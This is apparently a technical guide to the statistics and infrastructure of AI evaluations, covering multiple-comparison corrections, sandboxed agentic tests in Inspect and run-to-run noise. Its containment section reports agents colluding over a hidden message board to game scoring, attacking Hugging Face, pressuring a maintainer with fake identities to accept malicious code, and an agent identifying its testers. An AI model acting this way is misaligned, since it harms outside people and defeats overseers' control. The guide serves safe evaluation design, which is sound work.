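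Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed the more lenient goal of limiting the expected share of alarms that are false. Their method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/20, the second smallest with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on. The evaluator finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then flags that benchmark and all those with smaller p-values. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that this works for independent tests.

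Suppose the drop from 820 to 800 occurs on one of the 20 benchmarks, four others have smaller p-values, and the remaining 15 are all above 0.05:

| Benchmark | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| B | 0.004 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| C | 0.007 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| D | 0.009 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| 820 to 800 | 0.028 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |

Without a correction, all five count as regressions. The Holm correction flags only A, and Benjamini–Hochberg flags A through D. Neither flags the drop from 820 to 800.

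Correcting for multiple comparisons makes a real loss harder to detect. Suppose the candidate has truly lost 2 points on one of the 20 benchmarks, with the same number of items and rate of disagreement as in the example. An uncorrected one-sided test detects the loss 64% of the time, but a test at the Bonferroni level detects it only 21% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the Bonferroni test would need about 3,300 items, compared with 1,540 for the uncorrected test. Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg do little better here, because their thresholds loosen only when other benchmarks also have small p-values.

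Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false alarms but makes real regressions easier to miss. That is a bad tradeoff if a missed regression would reach millions of users and a false alarm only leads to one more test. The developer can instead skip the correction and retest any benchmark that raises an alarm, using new items. With 20 benchmarks and no real change, this means about one unnecessary retest per candidate. Reusing the same items would be less useful, because a candidate that scored badly only because of which items were chosen would score badly again.

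Corrections for multiple comparisons make more sense for claims of improvement. If a developer plans to announce an improvement on at least one of 20 benchmarks, each extra benchmark adds another chance of a false claim. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) makes this distinction for product experiments at Spotify, where teams correct for the metrics they hope to improve but not for the "guardrail" metrics that must not get worse.

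A gate that requires non-inferiority on all 20 benchmarks needs no correction for multiple testing to guard against harmful releases. A candidate that is unacceptably worse on one benchmark must pass that test by luck, and the other 19 tests can only make its release less likely. But the gate can also reject most good candidates. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, point out that with ten independent guardrail metrics, each tested with 80% power, a harmless change passes all ten less than 11% of the time. With 20, it passes about 1% of the time.

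They remedy this by raising the power of each test. Each test needs 99% power to give an unchanged candidate at least an 80% chance of passing all 20. With a 2-point margin and 10% disagreement, that takes about 4,600 items per benchmark. Few benchmarks are that large, so the developer may have to accept wider margins or require the candidate to pass fewer benchmarks.

**Combining benchmarks.** Kübler and colleagues also offer tests that give one result for a whole suite. The pooled test adds up the lost and gained items across all benchmarks, which works well if the damage is widespread. With about 20,000 items, it detected a drop of 0.29 points in a version of Llama 3.3 70B that stored its working memory at lower precision (p = 0.025). Another test uses the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a drop and corrects for the number of benchmarks searched. For one compressed version of Llama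 3.1 8B, this test gave a p-value of 0.014 while the pooled test gave 0.21, so pooling may have hidden damage in one area. Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of their three tests has a p-value below 5%, which could produce false alarms up to 15% of the time.

### What evalci automates

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library, published in July 2026, that does most of these calculations from a table of item scores. The library reads saved results from lm-evaluation-harness and HELM. Its `compare` function returns the difference between two models with a bootstrap interval and a p-value. `multi_compare` tests every pair of models and applies the Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Other functions calculate clustered intervals and the number of items a test needs.

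Chandrahas checked the intervals, McNemar's test and the corrections against statsmodels, an established statistics package. For small samples, the paired permutation test, which randomly swaps the two models' scores on each item, matched a count of every possible swap. In 200 simulated trials, the bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. The library's 100 automated tests cover 92% to 99% of its core statistical code. These checks show that the library calculates the formulas correctly, but the user still has to choose the right one.

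Chandrahas reanalysed the MMLU scores of nine models from the Llama 3 report. After a Holm correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o. Without the correction, all three would have been significant in an ordinary unpaired test. The report gave only average scores, so Chandrahas could not run a paired test, which might have confirmed more of the gaps.

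Two of evalci's defaults matter for a regression test. Its standard power formula assumes that the models answer separate sets of items, so it gives a sample size of about 6,000 items for the drop from 820 to 800, instead of 1,950. A simulation option accounts for shared difficulty. Its McNemar test is two-sided and includes a small correction for samples of this size, so the example's p-value is 0.057 although the paired interval just excludes zero. The library has no separate non-inferiority test, but an evaluator can compare the lower end of the interval from `compare` with the margin.

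## Building, running and containing a sandboxed agentic evaluation

An agentic evaluation needs a computer for the agent to work on, code to carry out its commands, and a way to check what it did. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, supplies all three. The example here is the login repair described earlier, in which the agent has to fix code that can let someone in when they leave the password field empty.

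### One task from start to finish

An evaluator could define the task like this:

```python
from inspect_ai import Task, task
from inspect_ai.agent import react
from inspect_ai.dataset import Sample
from inspect_ai.scorer import (
    CORRECT, INCORRECT, Score, accuracy, scorer, stderr)
from inspect_ai.tool import bash
from inspect_ai.util import sandbox

@scorer(metrics=[accuracy(), stderr()])
def hidden_tests():
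    async def score(state, target):
        tests = open("test_login.py").read()
        await sandbox().write_file("/tmp/test_login.py", tests)
        result = await sandbox().exec(
            ["python", "-m", "pytest", "/tmp/test_login.py"],
            cwd="/app", timeout=60)
        return Score(value=CORRECT if result.success else INCORRECT,
                     explanation=result.stdout)
    return score

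@task
def login_repair():
    return Task(
        dataset=[Sample(
            input="The login code in /app accepts empty passwords. Fix it.",
            files={"/app/login.py": "login.py"})],
        solver=react(tools=[bash(timeout=120)]),
        scorer=hidden_tests(),
        sandbox=("docker", "compose.yaml"),
        message_limit=100, token_limit=1_000_000, time_limit=3600)
```

The dataset has one entry, which Inspect calls a sample. Its `input` is the instruction for the model, and `files` lists what Inspect copies into the sandbox. Larger evaluations load their samples from a file or an online dataset, and UK AISI's guide shows how to specify which columns hold the instruction and the target answer. This sample has no target because the scorer tests the code directly.

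The solver is `react`, a simple scaffold that comes with Inspect. A run goes like this:

1. Inspect starts a new container, set up as `compose.yaml` describes, and copies `login.py` into it.
2. It sends the model the instruction and a description of two tools. One is `bash`, which runs shell commands. The other is `submit`, which the scaffold adds so that the model can say it has finished.
3. The model replies with a tool call, for example a `bash` command that prints `login.py`.
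4. Inspect runs the command in the container and collects the output and any error messages.
5. It adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the model calls `submit` or the run reaches a limit.

A tool call is structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. The harness controls whether and how to run it, so the model never runs anything itself. If a command takes longer than 120 seconds, Inspect stops it and sends a timeout message to the model, which can then try something else. If the model replies without calling a tool, the scaffold prompts it to continue.

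Without limits, a stuck agent could run for days. In Inspect, `message_limit` caps the number of messages in the conversation, `token_limit` caps the tokens the model reads and writes, and `time_limit` caps the elapsed time in seconds. `working_limit` also caps time, but excludes time spent waiting for an overloaded server.

It is easy to misjudge which limit will end a run. Each step adds two messages, the model's reply and the tool's result, so 100 messages allow just under 50 steps. But the model rereads the conversation at every step. If the opening instructions take 1,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, then over k steps the model reads

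1,000 + 3,000 + 5,000 + … + (2,000k − 1,000) = 1,000 × k² tokens.

A budget of one million tokens therefore runs out after about 31 steps, well before the message limit. Ten million tokens allow 100 steps, only about three times as many for ten times the budget. The agent gets more steps if the scaffold shortens the conversation, for example by summarising old steps.

**Scoring.** When the run ends, Inspect calls the scorer, which in this example copies the test file into the container and marks the run correct if every test passes. The agent cannot read the tests during the run because the file is not in the container until then. Inspect also scores runs that reached a limit, so an agent that repaired the code but ran out of tokens before submitting still passes.

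The log holds the configuration, the full transcript, the score, the number of tokens used and any limit that ended the run. Evaluators should check whether a limit ended the run before they interpret a low score, because a failure is better evidence of inability if the agent gave up than if it was still working when the tokens ran out.

### Why the model and the harness stay outside

Inspect and the model both run outside the sandbox. Inspect sends commands in, and only their results come out. According to UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, Inspect therefore initiates and explicitly allows everything that happens inside.

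The harness runs outside the agent's container because it holds the hidden tests, the log and the API key for the model. If it ran inside, an agent with a shell could read the tests, alter its own score or use the key for something else. With the harness outside, an agent that deletes every file in its container ruins only that run, and the log survives. When a developer tests an unreleased model, the separation also keeps the model's weights off the machine that the agent controls.

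This arrangement also lets the evaluator replace one part without changing the others. For example, the evaluator can move the login task from a container to a virtual machine by changing the `sandbox` line, without editing the scaffold.

Some scaffolds, such as Claude Code, have to run inside the sandbox because they are complete programs designed to run on the machine where they edit files. Inspect SWE, a package in UK AISI's list of extensions, runs Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI as agents in Inspect. The scaffold runs in the sandbox, but Inspect relays the scaffold's requests to the model, so the model and the access key stay outside.

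The separation has a weak point because the harness has to process the agent's output, which an agent could design to exploit a flaw in the harness. In its 2025 description of the toolkit, the institute treated such an attack on Inspect's own code as a future risk and said it was considering defences.

A sandbox can also reveal more than its builders intend. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes how, in April 2026, the institute put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This matters for validity as well as security, because an agent that knows who is testing it may behave differently.

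### Docker, Kubernetes or a virtual machine

The institute's toolkit has three plugins for Inspect. They differ in scale and in what separates the agent from the host (the underlying physical or cloud machine).

| Sandbox | What separates the agent from the host | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Docker Compose | Containers on one machine, which share the host's kernel (the core of its operating system) | Coding tasks and small simulated networks |
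| Kubernetes | Containers spread over many machines, which also share a kernel by default | Large numbers of parallel runs and more complex networks |
| Proxmox | Virtual machines, each with its own kernel | High-risk tests and tasks that need a complete operating system |

Kubernetes mainly adds scale by starting and stopping containers as demand changes. It doesn't make ordinary containers harder to escape. These containers share a kernel with the host, and a flaw in that kernel could let a program in any of them reach the host. A program in a virtual machine would also have to get past the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart, but virtual machines start more slowly and use more memory.

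The protection a test needs depends partly on the candidate model. In March 2026 UK AISI released SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of containers. Before running a dangerous-capability test in Docker, a developer should know the model's result on an escape benchmark like this one, and should run the escape benchmark itself somewhere safer than Docker.

The institute advises evaluators to consider three kinds of isolation separately. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model has and whether it can run code. Host isolation stops it from compromising the machine hosting the sandbox. Network isolation controls which other systems it can reach, including the internet. The login repair needs a shell, but a container with no network connection is enough isolation. A research assistant that can only search the web cannot run code, so it poses little threat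 to the host, but its searches go to real websites.

Strong isolation of one kind doesn't make up for weak isolation of another. For example, an agent in a very secure virtual machine can still message a stranger if it has open internet access.

Harbor, the framework behind Terminal-Bench 2.0, puts each task in a standard package with three parts. *Sandboxed agent evals with Harbor* (Altunyan, 2026) describes these as an environment definition, an instruction and a verifier that inspects the container after the agent stops. For the login repair, they would be the container's configuration, the sentence that asks for the fix and the hidden tests. Evaluators can use the two frameworks together, because Meridian Labs' *Inspect Harbor* runs Harbor tasks through Inspect, in Docker by default.

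### Choosing how to score a run

Tests on the final state, like the hidden tests above, work whenever success leaves something code can check, such as a working program, a corrected database record or a file with the right contents. They do not depend on what the agent says about its work. They also do not check how the agent did the work, so an agent that fixes the login but deletes the customer records passes unless someone wrote a test for the records.

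Cybersecurity evaluations often use flags. A flag is a secret string that the evaluator hides where an agent should be able to read it only after a successful attack. The scorer checks whether the agent's answer contains the flag, and a long random string makes a lucky guess practically impossible. With only one flag at the end, an agent that fails at the last step scores zero, the same as an agent that never started. Evaluations of long attacks therefore need flags or other checks at intermediate points.

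Flags come from capture-the-flag competitions, which human security experts enter for practice. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute moved beyond adapting these challenges because they were too simple and unrealistic, and rarely included the monitoring a real defender would have. The institute began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several operating systems, a realistic layout and defensive tools.

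Some results have no single correct form. If an agent writes a summary of a security investigation, a test can check that the file exists but not that the explanation makes sense. A model grader can score the summary against a rubric, preferably one with specific factual criteria, such as "names the compromised account", instead of general ones about quality. Before relying on the grader, the evaluator should compare its scores with those a few people give the same outputs.

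Reading transcripts by hand is slow, but it can uncover things nobody thought to test for. Evaluators can save it for the runs that matter most to the decision. They should read the successes before claiming that a model has a dangerous capability, in case the agent found a shortcut. If they plan to claim that it lacks one, they should first check the failures for missing tools, refusals and unclear instructions. Software such as Inspect Scout and Docent, both in UK AISI's list, can search or summarise thousands of transcripts and pick out those a person should read.

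| Scoring method | Good fit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on the final state | Software repair, changes to records | Misses damage that no test covers |
| Flags | Attacks with a definite goal | Shows that the agent obtained the secret, not how |
| Model grader | Written reports, conduct towards a customer | Can misjudge, and needs checking against people |
| Human reading | Surprising results, high-stakes claims | Too slow for every run |

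Most serious evaluations combine code, model and human grading. A customer-service test might check the account record with code, grade the conversation with a model, and have a person review every run where the two results differ.

### Getting the model's best performance

The same model can look harmless or dangerous depending on how the evaluator sets up the run. An evaluator running a regression test only has to treat both models alike, but one testing for a dangerous capability needs a setup at least as good as a determined attacker would build.

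**Scaffold and tools.** A model that has to write every network request by hand may fail a task it would complete with a standard security toolkit. The scaffold also determines what the model remembers when a conversation gets too long, and a poor summary can make an agent repeat finished work. Developers should improve the scaffold on practice tasks and not look at the scored tasks until it is ready. Otherwise, their prompts may contain hints for the scored tasks.

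If an agent succeeds in 5% of runs, a single run will probably fail, but ten independent runs have a 40% chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁰). An attacker can often try again, so the single-run rate may not be the relevant one. The `attempts` setting in `react` lets an agent continue after a wrong submission. This suits a break-in task, because a real attacker would know whether the break-in had worked. The setting would overstate a model's ability on a task where a real user gets no such signal, such as diagnosing a fault from old records.

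**Refusals and safeguards.** As on a static benchmark, a model that refuses a task can get the same score as one that can't do it. To measure capability, developers can test a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and switch off classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests. They can sometimes fine-tune the model for tool use or for the subject of the test. They should then repeat the tasks with all safeguards on, and count refusals separately in both runs.

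**Token budget.** In early 2026, UK AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt improved results by up to 59%, and performance had not levelled off. When it tested Claude Mythos Preview that spring, results also kept improving up to 100 million tokens, the most it tried. In a later summary of work on agents' compute limits, UK AISI says that raising the limit changes how capable models look, how hard a task they can solve, and how fast the frontier seems to be advancing.

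A small token budget does little to weaken a rule-in claim, because one success can be enough. If the agent succeeds with 10 million tokens, nobody needs to test it with 100 million before restricting access.

A limited token budget weakens a rule-out claim, that a model lacks a capability, far more than a claim that it has one. An evaluator who stopped each run at 10 million tokens could correctly report that the model failed every time, but an attacker could overturn the conclusion by paying for more tokens, which takes no expertise. More runs at the same budget would not fix this, just as trying more badly written prompts does not make up for poor elicitation.

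Evaluators can check whether the token budget is limiting a model's score by running a sample of tasks at several budgets, such as 1, 10 and 100 million tokens. If the success rate is still rising at the highest budget, they have not found the model's limit. A flat curve applies only to the scaffold tested, because better memory handling could make the extra tokens useful. Careful evaluators who conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability therefore state the budget, scaffold and tools they used, and explain why the attackers of concern are unlikely to have better ones.

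### Three failures of containment

Good elicitation means giving a capable agent powerful tools, plenty of time and few safeguards. In 2026, three organisations disclosed that agents in such tests had acted against real systems.

The largest incident began in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat over 7–13 July. This led to an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of the world's public AI models and datasets. About 700 agents joined the attack.

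OpenAI let outsiders investigate the agents at its premises for six days. Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, report the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that the agents seemed to be acting mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The evaluation had treated each agent as a separate experiment in its own sandbox, but the agents were no longer separate once they could exchange messages, and a weakness that one found was available to hundreds.

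The UK AI Security Institute had its own incident later that month, which UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes in more detail. The institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

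The failure was in network isolation. The institute ran the agents in virtual machines, which kept them away from its other systems, but deliberately gave them internet access. No agent broke out of its sandbox, so stronger virtual machines would not have prevented the failure. The institute had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as it normally did in such tests, to measure the models' full ability.

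The report gives several reasons for what happened. The task was difficult, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the intended scope. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed for the task. Nobody had told them to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for those earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities grew.

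The institute discovered the activity through its general security monitoring, which detected unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. It ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had started on 25 July, and the institute had not been monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran.

The figures do not give a reliable rate of misbehaviour. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) included an unsanctioned action, but one agent took most of those actions in a single sustained effort. That agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. As at OpenAI, runs that were supposed to be independent influenced one another, this time through a public website.

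Anthropic reported four incidents in which a configuration error connected Claude to the open internet during cybersecurity evaluations built by an outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic then searched a large body of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The company has since added real-time monitoring, hardened its sandboxes and tightened its controls on training, according to *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026).

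An evaluator can guard against that error with a simple check. Before each run, the harness can try to reach a few outside addresses from inside the sandbox and cancel the run if any responds. This check matters more when the evaluator tells the agent in the prompt that everything is simulated, because the agent then has a reason to treat a real company's server as part of the exercise.

### What the institute changed

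UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it had finished the first phase of its security work, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most evaluations. It had made the three changes promised in its incident report.

**Internet access.** The institute already used fine-grained network controls, which can let an agent reach one site but not another, in its other evaluations. It committed to building them into its cyber ranges too. The cyber tests previously had internet access by default, but now someone has to justify access for each evaluation.

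**Live monitoring.** The new monitoring is meant to follow an evaluation as it runs and flag or block actions outside its scope. Inspect's approval policies could serve as one layer of this, since they can check each tool call before it runs and pass doubtful ones to a person. This check covers the command but not everything the command sets off, so it works best alongside network traffic monitoring.

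**Evaluation design.** Evaluators are to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task, and to limit in advance how far beyond the task it could go. The institute is also adding checks that each task is specified correctly and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. These checks also improve the measurement, because failure at an impossible task doesn't measure a model's ability.

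The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security and intelligence agency, published similar advice in November. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) tells organisations to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, to give it only short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. An instruction to stay within the test network is worth including, but it cannot be the only barrier in a test of what the model does with its safeguards off.

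### Realism and safety

The institute had good reason to allow internet access. Real attackers have it, so a test without it can understate what a model would do for them.

Many tests don't need the open internet. If a model completes a realistic attack in a closed range with only preinstalled tools, it has shown the capability without putting anyone outside at risk. Internet access matters only if the model fails and the developer wants to conclude that it lacks the capability, so it makes sense to run the closed test first.

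After a failure, the transcripts often show what the agent was missing, since blocked downloads and failed searches appear in them. The evaluator can then supply those things one at a time:

| Step | What the agent gains | What remains unrealistic or risky |
|---|---|---|
| Preinstall more tools | Common software without a download | The evaluator has to guess what it will need |
| Add local copies of software libraries and documentation | Most of what a programmer looks up | The copies go out of date |
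| Simulate websites and people | Targets outside the main network | The agent may notice that they are fake |
| Allow a short list of real sites | Current information | A permitted site may let users post or upload |
| Open the internet, with live monitoring | Nearly everything an attacker has | An action may do harm before anyone stops it |

The institute's own incident shows the problem with relying on a list of permitted sites. The agent attempted its most serious actions on GitHub, a code-sharing site that many evaluators would permit because agents download tools from it. Evaluators would need to allow downloads but block posting, which a list of site names alone can't do.

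Researchers can also use simulations to study the misconduct itself. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out similar unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did, in simulations with no real victims. It is uncertain whether a model would do the same if it believed the targets were real. A live test would not necessarily settle this, because the institute could not establish what the agents in the July incident had believed either.

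Monitoring can also change the score. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30 of 100 runs and fails in 60, and a monitor stops the other ten for leaving the permitted scope. The success rate is 30% if the stopped runs count as failures, 33% if they are excluded, and 40% if they count as successes. For a rule-out claim, the developer should use the highest figure, because an attacker would not have stopped those runs.

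## Estimating the noise in agentic scores

An agent that completes 60% of a benchmark's tasks might complete 57% or 64% in another test, for three main reasons. The other test might use easier or harder tasks. The agent may succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next. The hardware, time limits and scaffold may also help the agent or hold it back.

Repeated runs average out the chance differences between runs, but they don't make up for having too few tasks. They also don't correct for a poor set-up, because every run has the same memory limit and scaffold. Some parts of the set-up, such as server load, do vary at random, but their effects average out only if the evaluator spreads the runs over different times and days.

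### How much scores change from run to run

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 transcripts on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug reports from real projects. They tested three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations on the full benchmark ten times.

Within each combination, the best and worst passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. With one scaffold, for example, Qwen3-32B scored from 21.4% to 26.4% in the same configuration, so a developer who ran the benchmark once could have reported either figure.

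The gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of passes, so the standard deviation is a better measure. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. If two agents each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between their scores on a single pass each has a standard error of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points. A gain then has to exceed about 4 points to be significant at the 5% level.

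Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the noise. Qwen3-32B's score still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% with the same scaffold. Tiny rounding differences, which depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests, can change which token is most probable.

One changed token can alter the rest of an agent's run. In a task from Django, a framework for building websites, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". One agent searched a single file and failed because it put its change in the wrong place. The other searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

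Setting the temperature to zero can also change the average score. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for agentic coding, fell from 31.4% to 20.4% with one scaffold, while Devstral-2, a larger coding model, stayed at about 63.5%. As with static benchmarks, the evaluator should test the model at the temperature people will use.

To detect a true gain of Δ points 80% of the time, each agent needs

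n = 2 × (2.80 × σ / Δ)²

full passes, where σ is the standard deviation of a single pass. With σ at 1.5 points, a 2-point gain takes nine passes per agent and a 1-point gain takes 36. At the $595 per pass estimated earlier for Claude Sonnet 4.5, comparing two agents would cost about $10,700 for the 2-point gain and $43,000 for the 1-point gain. Even then, the result would apply only to these 500 tasks, because the calculation leaves out the uncertainty from how the benchmark's makers chose them.

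### pass@k and pass^k

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent solves the same tasks every time. Evaluators can measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate.

Suppose the evaluator runs each task m times, and the agent succeeds in c of those runs. The estimators are

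pass@k = average over tasks of [ 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k) ]

pass^k = average over tasks of [ C(c, k) / C(m, k) ]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a.

For a task with six successes in ten runs, there are 120 ways to choose three runs. Four contain only failures and 20 contain only successes. The task's pass@3 is therefore 116/120, or 96.7%, and its pass^3 is 20/120, or 16.7%. The simpler method of cubing the observed 60% gives 21.6% for pass^3, but its estimates are too high on average. The observed rate is sometimes above the true rate and sometimes below it, and cubing magnifies the overestimates more than the underestimates.

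DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4% with R2E-Gym, the scaffold its developers used in training. Bjarnason and colleagues put its pass@5 at 52.9% and its pass^5 at 15.5%. So in a typical set of five attempts, the agent solves 15.5% of the tasks every time, fails 47.1% every time, and solves the other 37.4% in some attempts but not others.

These figures can't be worked out from the 34.4% alone. If every task had a 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would be 1 − 0.656⁵, or 88%, and pass^5 would be 0.5%. The true figures are much closer together because the agent nearly always succeeds at some tasks and hardly ever at others. An evaluator who applies the formula for independent attempts to a benchmark's average will therefore overstate how much retrying helps.

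The right measure depends on the release question. pass@k suits a dangerous capability if an attacker can retry and recognise a success. pass^k suits a product that has to work every time without supervision, such as an agent that issues refunds. Both require at least k runs of every task, so five runs per task are too few to estimate pass@10.

### A worked example with 100 tasks

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks five times each and succeeds in 300 of the 500 runs, a score of 60%. The error bar depends on how similar the results are across runs of the same task. The within-task correlation is 0 if the result of one run doesn't help predict the next run of that task, and 1 if every run of a task has the same result. In this example, the correlation is 0.6.

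That value is realistic. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need web research. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, correlations range from about 0.5 to 0.8.

A single run with a 60% chance of success has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The correlation splits this into two parts:

variance between tasks = 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.144

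variance within tasks = 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.096

For n tasks with m runs each, the standard error of the score is

SE = √( 0.144 / n + 0.096 / (n × m) ).

With 100 tasks and five runs, this is √(0.00144 + 0.000192), or 4.0 points. More runs cannot bring the error below √0.00144, or 3.8 points:

| Runs per task | Error if all runs were independent | Error for tasks of this kind | Error for these 100 tasks only |
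|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 4.9 points | 3.1 points |
| 5 | 2.2 points | 4.0 points | 1.4 points |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 3.9 points | 0.7 points |
| No limit | 0 | 3.8 points | 0 |

Treating the 500 runs as independent gives 2.2 points, which would be right for 500 different tasks with one run each. Mustahsan and colleagues give the formula that assumes independence early in their paper, but the variance formula they give later leads to the correct figure here, 4.0 points.

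**The task-level bootstrap.** An evaluator can get the 4.0 points without estimating a correlation, by resampling whole tasks and keeping all five runs of each together. This code does that for a table with one row per task and one column per run, and also calculates the error for the fixed set of tasks:

```python
import numpy as np

runs = np.load("runs.npy")     # 100 rows, 5 columns, each entry 0 or 1
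n, m = runs.shape
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)

picks = rng.integers(0, n, size=(10_000, n))
tasks_of_this_kind = runs.mean(axis=1)[picks].mean(axis=1).std(ddof=1)
these_tasks_only = np.sqrt(runs.var(axis=1, ddof=1).mean() / (n * m))
```

**Which figure to use.** The choice depends on what the developer wants to conclude:

| Question | Standard error |
|---|---|
| How well would the agent do on other tasks of this kind? | 4.0 points |
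| How well does it do on these 100 tasks, averaged over chance? | 1.4 points |
| Is a second, equally variable agent better on these 100 tasks? | 2.0 points for the difference |
| Is the second agent better on other tasks of this kind? | About 3.1 points for the difference |

An error of 1.4 points is right if the developer cares only about these tasks, for example because they are a customer's own workflows. The error is 4.0 points for a claim about coding ability in general.

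The last row assumes a correlation of 0.8 between the two agents' true success rates, so tasks that are hard for one are mostly hard for the other. The developer can then resample the paired differences, task by task. More runs reduce the error here, as they do in paired comparisons on static items. The error is 5.0 points with one run per task, 3.1 with five and 2.6 with 20.

**More tasks or more runs.** To estimate a single agent's score, it is better to spend the budget on new tasks than on repeat runs, as with static items. But agentic tasks are expensive to build, so developers often run out of them quickly. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend adding runs only once there are no new tasks left to add.

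They also suggest trusting a gain in accuracy only if the within-task correlation rises too, on the grounds that a higher correlation means a more consistent agent. But in their own results on GAIA's hardest questions, the agent with the higher correlation had the noisier score. GPT-4o had a success rate of 6.6% and a correlation of 0.30, while GPT-5 had 44.2% and 0.63. The variance within tasks works out at about 0.043 for GPT-4o and 0.092 for GPT-5. GPT-4o's results varied less because it nearly always failed.

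**When every run fails.** Repeated runs are especially easy to misread in a test of dangerous capabilities. If an agent fails all five runs of all 20 tasks, the Wilson interval for 100 independent runs has an upper limit of 3.7%. If the runs of each task always agree, the test provides only 20 independent results, and the limit is 16.1%, as calculated earlier. The evaluator can't tell from 100 failures how strongly runs of the same task are correlated, so 16.1% is the safer limit to use when claiming that the model lacks the capability.

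### What task-level resampling does to a leaderboard

The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard ranks agents by their success on 89 tasks, with at least five runs of each. Its public records contain 52,104 runs by 26 agents. Treating these runs as independent makes the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should be.

Of the 25 pairs of neighbours in the ranking, 24 are statistically indistinguishable after resampling whole tasks and applying a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for all 325 possible pairs of agents. The agents in places 5 to 13 all scored between 62% and 67%. About three-quarters of all pairs do differ significantly, so the leaderboard can separate agents that are far apart and show that an agent is near the top, but it can seldom show that an agent is better than the one just below it.

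More runs would not help much, because most agents are fairly consistent from run to run. The main limit on precision is the number of tasks. If an agent succeeds 65% of the time with a within-task correlation of 0.6, running each of 89 tasks five times gives a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 3.9.

### How memory limits change the test

Anthropic's February 2026 experiment with six resource settings, which found the 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 mentioned earlier, shows two ways hardware affects a score. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Under the strictest setting, each container got exactly that amount, and the system killed any container as soon as it went over. The other settings allowed more, and the most generous had no limit.

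Under the strictest setting, 5.8% of runs failed because of infrastructure errors. The rate fell to 2.1% when containers could use three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no limit. Containers need some headroom because a brief jump in memory use can exceed a hard limit and cause the run to fail.

Fixing these crashes hardly changed the score at up to three times the recommended resources. The differences were within the noise (p = 0.40), and many of the agents whose containers crashed were not on their way to a correct solution anyway.

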